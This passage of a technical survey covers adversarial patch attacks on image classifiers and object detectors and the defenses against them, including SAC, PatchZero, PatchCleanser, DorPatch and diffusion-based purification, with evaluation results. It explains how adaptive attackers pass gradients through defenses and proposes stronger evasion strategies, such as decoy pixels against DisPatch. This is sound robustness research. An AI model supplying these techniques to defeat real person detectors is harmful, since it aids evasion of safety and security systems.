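They called the second round self adversarial training. For each image they ran 200 steps of PGD against the U-Net itself, looking for a patch that made it mislabel as many pixels as possible. They then adjusted the weights so that it labelled that image correctly:

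$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(S_\theta(x),0)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x,l}\Big[\max_{p}L\big(S_\theta(A(x,p,l)),M_l\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_\theta$ is the U-Net with weights $\theta$, $M_l$ is the true mask for a patch at location $l$, and 0 is an empty mask. The weight $\lambda$ on clean images was 0.3.

The object detector does not appear in this formula. Training therefore takes less compute, because the U-Net is much smaller than the detector, and one U-Net can serve several detectors. Liu and colleagues put SAC in front of another detector, SSD, without retraining the U-Net. SSD then scored 38.8 mAP under attack with 100-by-100 patches and 44.4 on clean images.

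The idea is sound because an attacker needs a patch that both evades the U-Net and harms the detector, so a U-Net that caught every patch would stop the attack. But training only teaches the network to catch the patches that a 200-step search finds.

### Shape completion and its guarantee

An attacker may get the U-Net to miss part of a patch. Shape completion is meant to fill in the rest, and Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for it. They measure the U-Net's error by Hamming distance, the number of pixels on which two masks disagree, counting both missed patch pixels and false alarms. Let $\hat M$ be the U-Net's mask and $M$ the true mask of an $s$-by-$s$ patch. If

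$$\frac{d_H(\hat M, M)}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

then the completed mask covers every pixel of the patch. With $\gamma=0.37$ and a 100-by-100 patch, for example, the U-Net may get up to 3,700 pixels wrong.

The proof is that shape completion blacks out every possible square in the image whose distance from $\hat M$ is within the limit. If the true patch is within the limit, it is one of those squares, so it gets blacked out.

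The guarantee assumes that the image has only one patch and that it is a square of a listed size (25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels wide on COCO). If an image has two separate 100-by-100 patches and the U-Net marks both perfectly, each true square disagrees with the mask on the 10,000 pixels of the other patch. The distance is then 1.0, above any limit SAC uses, so shape completion returns nothing. Liu and colleagues' variant for unknown shapes also keeps the U-Net's own marks, so it would still cover both patches.

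The guarantee also assumes that the U-Net's error stays within $\gamma$, which is unproven. The choice of $\gamma$ weakens the guarantee further. If $\gamma$ is too low, no square qualifies. If it reaches 1, even an empty mask would black out the whole picture. SAC therefore starts $\gamma$ at 0.1 and raises it in steps (0.37, 0.56 and so on, up to 0.99) until some square qualifies.

If an attacker gets the U-Net to mark only a 25-by-25 corner of a 100-by-100 patch, a 25-pixel square matches that corner perfectly, so the search stops at a threshold of 0.1 and SAC blacks out little more than the corner. The true patch has a distance of about 0.94, so the guarantee does not apply, and more than 9,000 of its pixels stay visible. Experiments have to determine whether an attacker can make such a patch, so SAC is an empirical defense despite the proof.

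### How an attacker gets a gradient through the mask

Let $M_j$ now be 1 if SAC blacks out pixel $j$ and 0 if it does not, so the detector receives $\hat x_j=x_j(1-M_j)$. The gradient of the detector's loss with respect to a patch pixel $x_i$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=(1-M_i)\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat x_i}-\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat x_j}\,\frac{\partial M_j}{\partial x_i}$$

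The first part is the pixel's direct effect on the detector, which is zero if SAC masks the pixel. The second is the pixel's effect through the mask, whose true value is also zero almost everywhere because the mask comes from a threshold. The straight-through estimator replaces $\partial M_j/\partial x_i$ with the slope of the U-Net's probability, which the attacker can compute.

This gives the attacker more information than the identity approximation did against a hand-written mask, because the gradient still passes through the U-Net, and the attacker can use it to find which changes would make the U-Net less certain about a pixel.

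The gradient can still be a poor guide for the attacker. It is $\partial L/\partial\hat x_j$ measured while the patch is black, so it predicts the effect of slightly lightening a black square, not of uncovering the whole pattern. Suppose the loss is the product of two pixel values and SAC masks both pixels. The derivative for each pixel is the value of the other, which is 0, so the gradient gives the attacker no reason to uncover either pixel, although uncovering both would raise the loss.

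An attacker can avoid this by adding the patch finder's own score to the objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patch}}S_\theta(x)_i$$

The new term rewards every drop in the U-Net's probabilities, regardless of how the uncovered pixels would affect the detector's output. As with any detector-aware loss, the attacker has to tune $\lambda$.

### SAC's adaptive test

Liu and colleagues attacked SAC with the straight-through estimator, using the same images and number of steps as in their tests of the simpler defenses. With 100-by-100 patches on COCO, the detector with SAC scored 45.0 mAP under the static attack and 44.0 under the adaptive one, compared with 14.4 without a defense. SAC left the score on clean images at 49.0. Adversarially training the detector itself lowered the clean score to 40.2, and the trained detector scored only 18.6 under attack.

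They then repeated the adaptive attack with parts of SAC removed. The table gives mAP for 100-by-100 patches.

| Defense | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| U-Net after the first training round | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion (full SAC) | 44.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, a U-Net trained only on fixed patches added about four points, so attackers could bypass it nearly as easily as a hand-written rule. Self adversarial training accounted for most of the remaining gain. On the overhead images of xView, self adversarial training added only 4.3 points, while shape completion added 6.7.

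A one-point drop may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, so the three attacks described in the supplement matter. The first used the straight-through estimator at every threshold in the U-Net and in shape completion, and ignored the search over $\gamma$ on the backward pass. The second also passed a gradient through that search. The third replaced one threshold in shape completion with a smooth approximation of a maximum, because Liu and colleagues worried that the estimator would spread the gradient over squares that had no effect on the mask.

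They compared the attacks on 200 xView images under 48 search settings. The first attack was usually the strongest, and neither alternative beat it by as much as one point, so they used it for their main results. They suggest that the third attack did worse because it optimized against an approximation on the forward pass too.

This was more care than most designers had taken, but the three attacks differ only in how they pass the gradient through SAC's non-differentiable steps. All three try to raise the detector's loss, and none adds a term for evading the U-Net. If the patch is fully masked, their success therefore depends on how the detector responds to a black square.

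Liu and colleagues did find signs that the attack was adapting. Patches made against the U-Net alone had noise spread over the whole square, while patches made against full SAC had more structure, apparently to mislead shape completion. They also report that SAC very rarely missed a patch completely. More often, detection failed because the detector mistook the black square for a television, a traffic light or a suitcase, or because the patch had covered the object itself.

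### Ad-YOLO: the patch as one more object class

In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained the detector itself to find patches by adding a "patch" class to YOLOv2. For each box, YOLOv2 predicts a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class. The resulting detector, Ad-YOLO, reports the patch without erasing it and relies on training to still detect the person behind it.

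To get varied patches for training, they attacked YOLOv2, retrained it with the resulting patches and attacked it again, for three rounds. They ran 20 attacks across the original model and the three retrained ones and saved ten patches from each attack, for a total of 200. They used 160 for training and held back 40.

Ji and colleagues tested Ad-YOLO with a patch optimized against Ad-YOLO itself. The patch lowered Ad-YOLO's average precision for people only from 86.91 to 80.31, while a patch made for YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv2's from 88.13 to 33.93. The attack on Ad-YOLO had usable gradients because the defense is part of the detector and has no hard mask in front of it. The test was white-box in that sense, but the researchers reused the loss from the attack on YOLOv2 instead of designing a new one.

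The paper contains evidence that this attack was weak. The 40 held-back patches, made for other models, lowered Ad-YOLO's score to 77.82, compared with 80.31 on the same test photographs under the patch made specifically for Ad-YOLO. A white-box attacker could have used one of those 40 patches, so the search missed a stronger patch.

This may be because the loss lowered objectness, which earlier work had found to be the most effective target on ordinary YOLOv2. But objectness is not tied to any class, and Ad-YOLO also gives the box around the patch an objectness score. Part of the optimization may therefore have gone toward hiding the patch, which does not help hide the person. A loss that targets the person's class probability would avoid this.

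### NAPGuard: a separate patch detector

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, trained a detector whose only class is "patch". They used YOLOv5 and aimed mainly at naturalistic patches, whose fine detail they found to be closer to that of their surroundings. During training, the network also receives a sharpened copy of each image,

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$$

where $\nabla^2x$ measures how far the neighboring pixels lie above each pixel, so subtracting it exaggerates fine detail everywhere. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the network's internal features for the original and for the sharpened copy. The aim is to teach the network to recognize a patch even when its surroundings are just as detailed. When the detector is in use, NAPGuard also blurs areas that are rich in coarse, natural-looking detail.

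Wu and colleagues assembled 9,266 images with 25 patches from eight published attacks. An ordinary YOLOv5 trained on the same data scored 76.84 at locating patches, and NAPGuard scored 92.24. The special training alone gave 91.89, so the blurring added little. The supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024) reports that erasing the located areas raised a YOLOv5 object detector's AP50 from 1.20 to 78.86 under a patch from the T-SEA attack.

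None of these tests were adaptive, because the patches came from earlier attacks on ordinary detectors and nobody optimized one against NAPGuard. A fairly obvious adaptive attack is to lower the confidence that the network gives each patch box. Zheng and colleagues later did this for both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO by adding the defense's output to the loss. They also turned Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into a mask and erased the areas inside them, so their attacker had a reason to hide the patch, unlike Ji and colleagues' attacker.

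### PatchZero: training against the adaptive attacker

SAC's second training round used patches that fooled the U-Net, whether or not they harmed the detector. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues instead trained against patches optimized to defeat the whole system. PatchZero marks patch pixels with a segmentation network, PSPNet, again using a threshold of 0.5. It then widens the mask by a few pixels and fills it with the dataset's average color. It works in front of image classifiers, object detectors and video classifiers.

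Training has two stages:

1. The trainer makes patches against the classifier or detector alone and teaches PSPNet to find them.
2. Once PSPNet does this reliably, the trainer switches to BPDA attacks on the complete system, making new patches at every training step against the latest weights. On the backward pass a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, replaces the threshold.

The first stage is needed because an untrained PSPNet gives almost random gradients, and an attack that follows them would produce useless training patches.

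Xu and colleagues believe that their sigmoid gives a stronger attack than SAC's straight-through estimator, but they did not compare the two experimentally. The difference depends on how steep the sigmoid is. A gentle sigmoid has almost the same slope at every probability from 0 to 1, so its gradient differs from the straight-through estimator's by little more than a constant factor. A steep sigmoid gives almost no gradient where the network is confident, which is where the attacker most needs it.

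They claim that the defender wins this contest in the end, and that after enough alternation the network reliably finds adaptive patches, though they acknowledge that one might expect the attacker to win by moving last. The table gives accuracy for the two classification tasks, ImageNet and RESISC-45 (overhead scenes), and AP50 for the detection task, PASCAL VOC. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that tunes its own step size.

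| Task and attack | Clean | No defense, attacked | PatchZero, static | PatchZero, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 81.5 | 14.4 | 75.6 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD | 81.5 | 9.4 | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| RESISC-45, PGD | 92.9 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD | 92.9 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| PASCAL VOC, PGD | 75.3 | 10.9 | 66.1 | 60.0 |

PatchZero kept most of its benefit in every row, but the adaptive attacks were not very strong. On ImageNet, PGD ran for 100 steps of 0.01, which is just enough to take a pixel from black to white if every step goes the same way. AutoPGD and the attack on PASCAL VOC could change each pixel by at most 0.3, so they did not test patches whose pixels the attacker can set freely. AutoPGD did more damage than PGD to the undefended ImageNet classifier, but almost 15 points less against PatchZero. Because two similar attacks gave such different scores,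 a third may well lower the score further.

Xu and colleagues also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which makes fainter patches. Of their three attacks, it was the weakest against the undefended classifier but the hardest for PatchZero to defend against. In a separate static test, a PSPNet trained on AutoPGD patches kept 81.1% accuracy against AutoPGD but only 67.0% against the fainter patches. They did not report results for a BPDA version of this attack.

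On RESISC-45, PSPNet found 99.8% of patch pixels under the static AutoPGD attack and 98.8% under BPDA, yet the classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. Xu and colleagues think the few patch pixels the mask missed, mostly along the patch's border, account for some of the loss.

### What would refute PatchZero's claim

The claim is about a two-player game. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that do well against the worst patch,

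$$\min_\theta\max_p L(\theta,p)$$

but it only ever faces the patches that its own search finds. Alternating between the two players may settle on good weights. It may also go in circles, with the network learning to catch each new pattern and losing its hold on older ones. Or the network may become robust to the search used in training while other patches still get past it.

The simplest way to refute the claim is to freeze the final network and attack it with a better search, using more steps, several random starts and a loss term for evading PSPNet. The claim would fail if accuracy on ImageNet then fell close to the undefended 14%. In one failure case reported by Xu and colleagues, PatchZero missed a patch whose texture resembled the background, so an attacker could start the search from background pixels.

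One could detect cycling by attacking the network afresh after each stretch of training and testing later versions on patches made for earlier ones. As evidence, *PatchZero* gives its final scores and the observation that the patches became grainier as training went on, which suggests that the attack was still changing its approach.

Ji and colleagues ran a similar test on a different setup, retraining YOLOv2 on patches for three rounds with no patch class. Its average precision under a fresh attack went from 33.93 to 58.62, then 56.38, then 61.65. The first round added about 25 points, and the next two together added about three. Three rounds are too few to show how repeated attack and retraining would end, but the defender's gains were not steady.

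### What the training patches leave out

Later tests found that SAC added nothing under a different adaptive attack, and its training leaves room for that in several ways.

Liu and colleagues made each first-round patch for one image at one location by increasing Faster R-CNN's total loss. An attacker who wants to hide people usually makes one patch for many images and adds loss terms that favor smooth color changes and printable colors, which produces a different texture. Self adversarial training should help with unfamiliar textures because it searches for any patch that the U-Net misses. But nothing in that search favors smooth or printable patterns, so the U-Net may be trained on few of them.

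Every training patch was also a 100-by-100 square, and training images were 500 pixels wide. A patch worn on clothing grows and shrinks with the person's distance, and it can tilt or bend. SAC held up well when Liu and colleagues tested it on circles, triangles and other shapes with the same number of pixels, but those tests still placed the patches at random. A U-Net trained on randomly placed squares could partly rely on the patch looking out of place, and a pattern printed in the middle of a shirt doesn't look out of place. Shape completion also assumes a single patch, which is wrong for a photograph of several people wearing patches. To handle real printed patches, Liu and colleagues trained a separate, larger U-Net on 742 photographs of them. It cut the success rate of patches made without knowledge of SAC from 7.97% to 2.17%.

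Wu and colleagues' comparison suggests how much the choice of training patches matters. They retrained SAC and PatchZero using each defense's original procedure and tested how well each located patches from the eight attacks. SAC scored 0 on five of them, and PatchZero scored 0 on six. The comparison probably put both defenses at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues had to convert pixel masks into boxes to score them and guess how long to train PatchZero.

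Zheng and colleagues found that SAC performed much better when trained on more varied data. Under AdvCloak, an attack that prints patches on clothing, retraining raised the protected detector's AP50 from 4.17 to 71.29, although the larger training set contained no AdvCloak patches. The test was static, however, and an attacker who adapts to the retrained network can search for patterns that the larger set still lacks.

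## Defenses that cover or regenerate parts of the image

Because a defense that has to find the patch fails whenever it misses one, some defenses instead hide parts of the image in turn, or replace them with content from a generative model, to weaken the patch wherever it is. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker cannot know which part a given run will hide or which random numbers will be drawn, so the patch has to work across the possible choices.

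### A defense that hides one of four tiles

Suppose a defense hides one of an image's four tiles at random. The attack succeeds only if the patch's total strength in the three visible tiles is above 2.5. The attacker can put all the strength in one tile or spread it evenly across all four.

| Total strength | Placement | Score after hiding | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One tile | 4 or 0 | 3 | 75% |
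| 4 | Spread evenly | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | One tile | 3 or 0 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 3 | Spread evenly | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0% |

A spread patch keeps three quarters of its strength, so it succeeds only if its total strength is above 3.33. At strength 4, it keeps 3 and always succeeds, while the one-tile patch fails whenever the defense hides its tile. At strength 3, spreading is a mistake because the spread patch keeps only 2.25 and fails.

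The average score is the same for both placements, so an attacker who applies EOT to the raw score has no reason to prefer either. At strength 4, a loss that stops rising once the attack succeeds correctly favors the spread patch. With scores capped at 2.5, the average is 1.875 for one tile and 2.5 for the spread patch. At strength 3, the same loss gives 1.875 and 2.25, so it still favors the spread patch, which never works at that strength. Averaging over the random choices is a good guide when one patch can beat all of them, but it can mislead when no patch can.

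The defender could hide two tiles instead. The spread patch of strength 4 would then keep a strength of only 2 and always fail, but the classifier would have to recognize the object from half of the picture.

A defender can also try all four covers and compare the answers. The one-tile patch of strength 4 causes a wrong answer under three covers but not under the fourth, so the defender can detect it from the disagreement. The spread patch can cause the same wrong answer under all four.

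### PatchCleanser and DorPatch

PatchCleanser is a certified defense that works with any image classifier. By default, it makes 36 copies of the image, each with a square mask in a different position, and classifies them. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to each copy, trying every position, and looks for a copy whose label stays the same wherever the second mask goes.

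The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, and the patch to fit entirely under the mask in at least one position. A mask in that position removes every pixel the attacker controls. Combining it with any other mask therefore gives an image that the attacker cannot influence and the classifier labels correctly, so the predictions can never all be the same wrong label.

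*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024) dropped the second condition. Its attacker knows the classifier but not the defense, and may change a fixed share of the pixels anywhere in the image. Scattering the pixels was not enough to defeat PatchCleanser, which kept 56% to 63% accuracy against RP2, an earlier attack that uses several separate stickers, when the stickers covered 3% of the image. PatchCleanser kept this accuracy because its masks damaged the pattern. DorPatch therefore combines the usual attack loss with four other components.

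- **Image dropout:** At every step, the attack makes 128 copies of the patched image, removes random squares from each and optimizes the patch on all of them. The squares cover 1.5% to 12% of the image. This is EOT with covering as the random transformation.
- **Group lasso:** An attacker has to cut out and stick on each piece, so the pieces cannot be single pixels. The attack divides the image into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and penalizes $\sum_l\|M\odot G_l\|_2$, where $M$ marks the patch's pixels and $G_l$ selects block $l$. Because the norm is not squared, the penalty pulls as hard on a nearly empty block as on a full one, so many blocks end up completely empty.
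- **Density term:** The attack divides the image into 8 by 8 regions and penalizes the standard deviation of the number of patch pixels per region, which spreads the pieces out.
- **Structural term:** For each pixel, the attack multiplies the sum of its squared differences from its neighbors by the smallest of those differences. A pixel on an edge has at least one similar neighbor, so it costs little, while an isolated odd pixel costs a lot. Dividing by the variation in the original image steers the pieces toward busy areas, where people are less likely to notice them.

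The first stage of the optimization lets each pixel of $M$ take any value between 0 and 1, then keeps the blocks with the highest values, up to the allowed share of the image. The second stage fixes the mask and optimizes the colors. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, different covers may produce different wrong labels, which PatchCleanser would detect. DorPatch therefore switches partway through to targeting the wrong label that most of the covered copies already receive.

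He and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives results for patches covering 3% of the image and a PatchCleanser mask covering 6%. The last column gives the share of attacked images that received a wrong label and passed PatchCleanser's certification check.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong and certified |
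|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 6.2% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 0.0% | 58.4% | 0.4% |
| DorPatch without image dropout | 4.7% | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| DorPatch | 4.4% | 9.8% | 44.9% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from image dropout. Removing the density term raised accuracy from 9.8% to 10.9%, although PatchCleanser then certified fewer wrong labels. With patches covering 12% of the image, DorPatch lowered accuracy to 1.0%, and 83.1% of the attacked images received a certified wrong label. The attack also worked in print, where PatchCleanser's accuracy was at most 2.4% on photographs of two printed street signs with the pieces stuck on. Preparing the pieces took about 30 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for an ordinary single patch.

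These results do not refute PatchCleanser's proof. The proof covers only patches that fit under the mask, and DorPatch's pieces are spread across the image. The certificates on wrong answers are also true, since a certificate means that one additional patch of the covered size could not change the current answer, whether or not that answer is right. The danger is that a user may take the certificate as evidence that the label is right.

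PatchCleanser can apply two masks at once, but the first round then takes 630 classifications instead of 36, and certifying one image takes about 198,000. He and colleagues ran only the first round with two masks, and accuracy under DorPatch with 3% patches rose by about five points, to around 16%.

He and colleagues also attacked local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking with DorPatch, again using 3% patches. Accuracy was 35.9% with smoothing and 19.6% with watermarking, compared with more than 98% for both under LaVAN. They did not optimize DorPatch against either defense, so these are static results. Without DorPatch's structural term, accuracy with smoothing was 75.5%, probably because the patch then had more of the sharp changes that smoothing darkens. DorPatch also tends to place its pieces in busy areas, where smoothing is most active, and they expect that moving the pieces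 to calmer areas would weaken this defense further.

### How a diffusion model cleans an image

Covering removes information, and a generative model can try to put it back. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. During training, a network sees photographs with random noise added and learns to predict that noise. The noisy image at stage $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

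where $x_0$ is the original, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise increases. The model can create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Purification cleans an input by adding a moderate amount of noise, enough to hide an attacker's changes but not the main content, and then removing the noise with a diffusion model. DiffPure (2022) does this to the whole image.

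Diffusion purification works better against slight changes than against patches. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 of the full range is about 0.06. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the noise added during purification has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. A patch can change a pixel value by up to 2, about six times the noise's standard deviation. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *DIFFender* that DiffPure restored the rest of the image accurately but could hardly restore the area under a patch. Under their adaptive patch attacks, a classifier behind DiffPure had accuracies of only 10.4% and 15.3%.

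### Why gradients through denoising are hard to obtain

An attacker who wants the true gradient has to backpropagate through every denoising step. DiffPure can take hundreds of steps, each of which runs a network with tens of layers, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers. Ordinary backpropagation keeps every layer's intermediate values in memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 200 gigabytes.

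DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation backward in time to get the gradient. The method uses little memory and is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. Many designers of other defenses used BPDA and left the denoising out of the backward pass.

There are two better ways to save memory. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, stored only the image after each step. Their attack then works backward, rerunning one step at a time, computing its gradient and discarding the intermediate values, so memory use hardly grows even with 1,000 steps. This takes extra computation because each step runs twice. Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient through a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps.

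Randomness also makes the defense harder to attack, because it draws new noise on every run and often at every denoising step. Lee and Kim averaged over 20 draws at each of 200 attack steps. With a five-step surrogate, that takes 20,000 forward passes and as many backward passes through the denoising network for each image.

### What better gradients did to whole-image purification

Lee and Kim tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel. DiffPure had 74.38% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the surrogate. GDMP, which also steers the denoising toward the original image, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate attack. Without the steering, it had 75.23% and 38.44%, and with a different steering rule, 74.02% and 6.88%. The three versions of GDMP therefore looked about equally good under BPDA,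 although their accuracy under the surrogate attack differed by up to 32 points.

The results depended on the attack as well as the gradient. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, even with the surrogate, but 46.84% under PGD with averaging. Purification could also reduce robustness. Adding it to one adversarially trained classifier lowered accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%.

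DiffAttack reached almost the same result with a different method. It adds a loss that rewards differences between the noisy image at each step of adding noise and the partly cleaned image at the same step of removing it, which gives the attacker a signal from the intermediate steps as well as the end. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% under its designers' attack to 46.88% under DiffAttack. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%.

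*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the reported robustness of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each attacked image only once. Purification is random, and an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If each run independently fails 20% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs is about 89%.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging the gradient over all random purifications can weaken the attack, and they instead target the vulnerable purifications. The four tiles show how this can happen. At strength 3, the capped average leads to a spread patch that never succeeds, while a patch that leaves out one of the four cases succeeds in the other three.

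DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which denoising has trouble removing. According to *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purification methods to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes, so the 0.0% is not directly comparable with the 46.84%.

### DIFFender

DIFFender uses DiffPure's failure on patches to locate them. If the diffusion model restores everything except the patch, the poorly restored regions show where the patch is.

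1. DIFFender adds noise to the image and has the model predict the clean picture in one step. It compares pairs of predictions, averages the differences over three repetitions and marks the areas where the average exceeds a threshold.
2. A diffusion model built for filling gaps regenerates the marked areas from their surroundings.
3. Both stages take a text prompt, such as "adversarial" for finding the patch and "clean" for filling it in. The designers replaced these words with learned vectors, which they tuned on only eight attacked images.

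The adaptive attack ran for 100 steps, using the straight-through estimator for the threshold and BPDA with EOT for the diffusion steps. The description doesn't specify BPDA's backward-pass substitute or the number of random draws for EOT. The test set was 256 images that all the undefended classifiers had labelled correctly. With Inception v3, the defense with tuned prompts kept 81.5% accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack and 70.0% under LaVAN, compared with 0.0% and 8.3% without a defense. With fixed words as prompts, the defense kept 67.1% and 48.7%.

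The attacks in these experiments seem to have been weak. They left local gradient smoothing with 55.4% and 50.3% accuracy, although Chiang and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to between 3% and 14% on the same classifier. The images and patch sizes differ, but the gap is large. Attacks that overstate the robustness of smoothing may also overstate that of DIFFender, whose gradients are much harder to compute. Zheng and colleagues later included DIFFender in their comparison of patch defenses.

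### DiffPAD

Fu, Zhang and colleagues designed *DiffPAD* (WACV 2025) to avoid both the repeated predictions and the prompts.

1. DiffPAD shrinks the image, which damages the patch's fine detail, and has a diffusion model restore it to full size.
2. It measures how much the restored image differs from the input and sets a threshold from the average difference. The number of pixels above the threshold is its estimate of the patch's area.
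3. It slides a square window of that area over the image and stops where the window contains the most pixels above a second, fixed threshold.
4. It masks that square, and the same diffusion model fills it in.

The estimate of the patch's area relies on a theorem. If the patch covers $|A|$ pixels and $\epsilon$ limits its strength, the difference between the input $x$ and the restored image $\hat x$ satisfies, with high probability,

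$$\|\hat x-x\|\le 2\epsilon|A|+c$$

where $c$ does not depend on the patch. This is an upper bound, so it limits how large the difference can be. To catch every patch, the defender would need a lower bound, a guarantee that a patch of a given size always leaves a large difference. In experiments, Fu and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the difference and the best threshold, but they used static patches. An attacker could look for a coarse pattern that survives shrinking and restoration, and DiffPAD might then choose a window that is too small or in the wrong place.

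Their adaptive attack did not search for such a pattern. It used BPDA with the identity for the whole defense and ran for 100 steps, compared with 500 for their static attacks. They don't mention averaging over random draws. With Inception v3, DiffPAD's accuracy was 94.1% on clean images, 90.0% under Brown and colleagues' attack, and 88.3% under LaVAN.

The identity is a poor substitute for DiffPAD when computing gradients, as it was for a hard mask, because the resulting gradient contains no information about how to avoid the window. The gradient also describes how to change DiffPAD's replacement rather than the patch underneath. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how DiffPAD would perform against an attacker who targets its search for the patch. DiffPAD also assumes a single patch that fits in a square, so it isn't designed for DorPatch's scattered pieces.

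### DisPatch

Object detectors need a defense that preserves many objects at once. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) regenerates the whole image and then selects which parts to keep.

1. DisPatch lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells over the image, and a diffusion model regenerates the white cells from the black ones. It does the same with the colors swapped and joins the two halves into one regenerated picture.
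2. It measures how far each pixel has moved, smooths the result and uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split the pixels into a group that changed little and a group that changed a lot.
3. It replaces the pixels that changed a lot with their regenerated versions and keeps the rest.

Unlike a black square, the regenerated content rarely looks like a new object to the detector, so replacing a clean region by mistake does little harm. On clean photographs of people, the detector YOLOv3 scored 93.4 AP50 with DisPatch and 91.0 without it.

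The adaptive attack adds the average distance between the patch and its regenerated version to the usual loss, with weight $\alpha$. The attacker tries to make this distance small. The table gives YOLOv3's AP50 under AdvPatch, which hides people from detectors.

| Weight $\alpha$ | No defense | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (static) | 49.8 | 90.3 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 |
| 1.0 | 80.2 | 90.8 |
| 5.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 |

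The adaptive patches were weaker than the static one even without a defense. At $\alpha=5$, the patch barely harmed the undefended detector, so the 90.4 in that row is hardly evidence about DisPatch. Ma and colleagues observed that a larger weight helped patches escape detection but also weakened them. They found that the gradients of the two goals pointed in opposing directions almost throughout, and that neither loss had converged after 5,000 steps. They attribute the attack's failure to these problems.

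Ma and colleagues did not try Bryniarski and colleagues' selective or orthogonal attacks, which also address the problem of opposing gradients. The smallest nonzero weight they tested, 0.5, already removed more than half of the patch's effect on the undefended detector, so smaller weights would have been worth testing. They do not report how many random draws the attack used or explain how they passed gradients through the regeneration.

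The added term is also stricter than the attacker needs. A patch escapes if k-means puts it in the group that changed little, and that depends on the other pixels. Suppose 95 pixels change by 0.1 and five patch pixels change by 0.2, so k-means separates the patch perfectly. If one of the five changes by 1.0 instead, k-means puts that pixel in a group of its own and the other four in the background group. A small, conspicuous decoy might therefore protect the rest of the patch, though the smoothing step would blur the decoy, and it is unclear whether such a patch could still hide a person. Because the added term penalizes every change, it steers the search away from such patches.

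### Whether anyone has broken these defenses

The papers on DIFFender, DiffPAD and DisPatch report no attack that breaks a diffusion defense built for patches, nor do the re-tests of whole-image purification described above.

The drops from about 70% to 47% on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to patches. In those tests the attacker changed every pixel slightly, and the classifier received a purified version of every change. If a patch defense finds the whole patch and fills it in from clean surroundings, none of the attacker's changes reach the classifier, however accurate the gradients are. An attack on one of these three defenses therefore has to keep the defense from finding the whole patch, and none of the three adaptive tests tried this with gradients that the test's designers had shown to be accurate.

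## The same defenses tested side by side

Most of the scores so far come from the defenses' own designers, who chose the images, the patches and the attack. Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 each tested many defenses in one setup with adaptive attacks. Their rankings differ, largely because they paired the defenses with different detectors and attacked the same defense in different ways.

### The 2025 benchmark

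Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defenses, nine empirical and two certified, against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors. Some attacks ran on only one or two detectors, so there were 94 patches in total. Each patch was applied to 1,000 photographs, for 94,000 images. Nearly all the patches are meant to hide people from detectors, and in those images every labelled person carries one. The researchers optimized each patch against a detector but not against any defense, so the main results are for static attacks.

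The table gives the AP50 for detecting people with each of the nine empirical defenses. The second column is the average over detectors and hiding attacks, and the third is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defense | Average under attack | Lowest under attack | Clean images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32.1 |
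| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.46 |
| Smoothing | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.83 |
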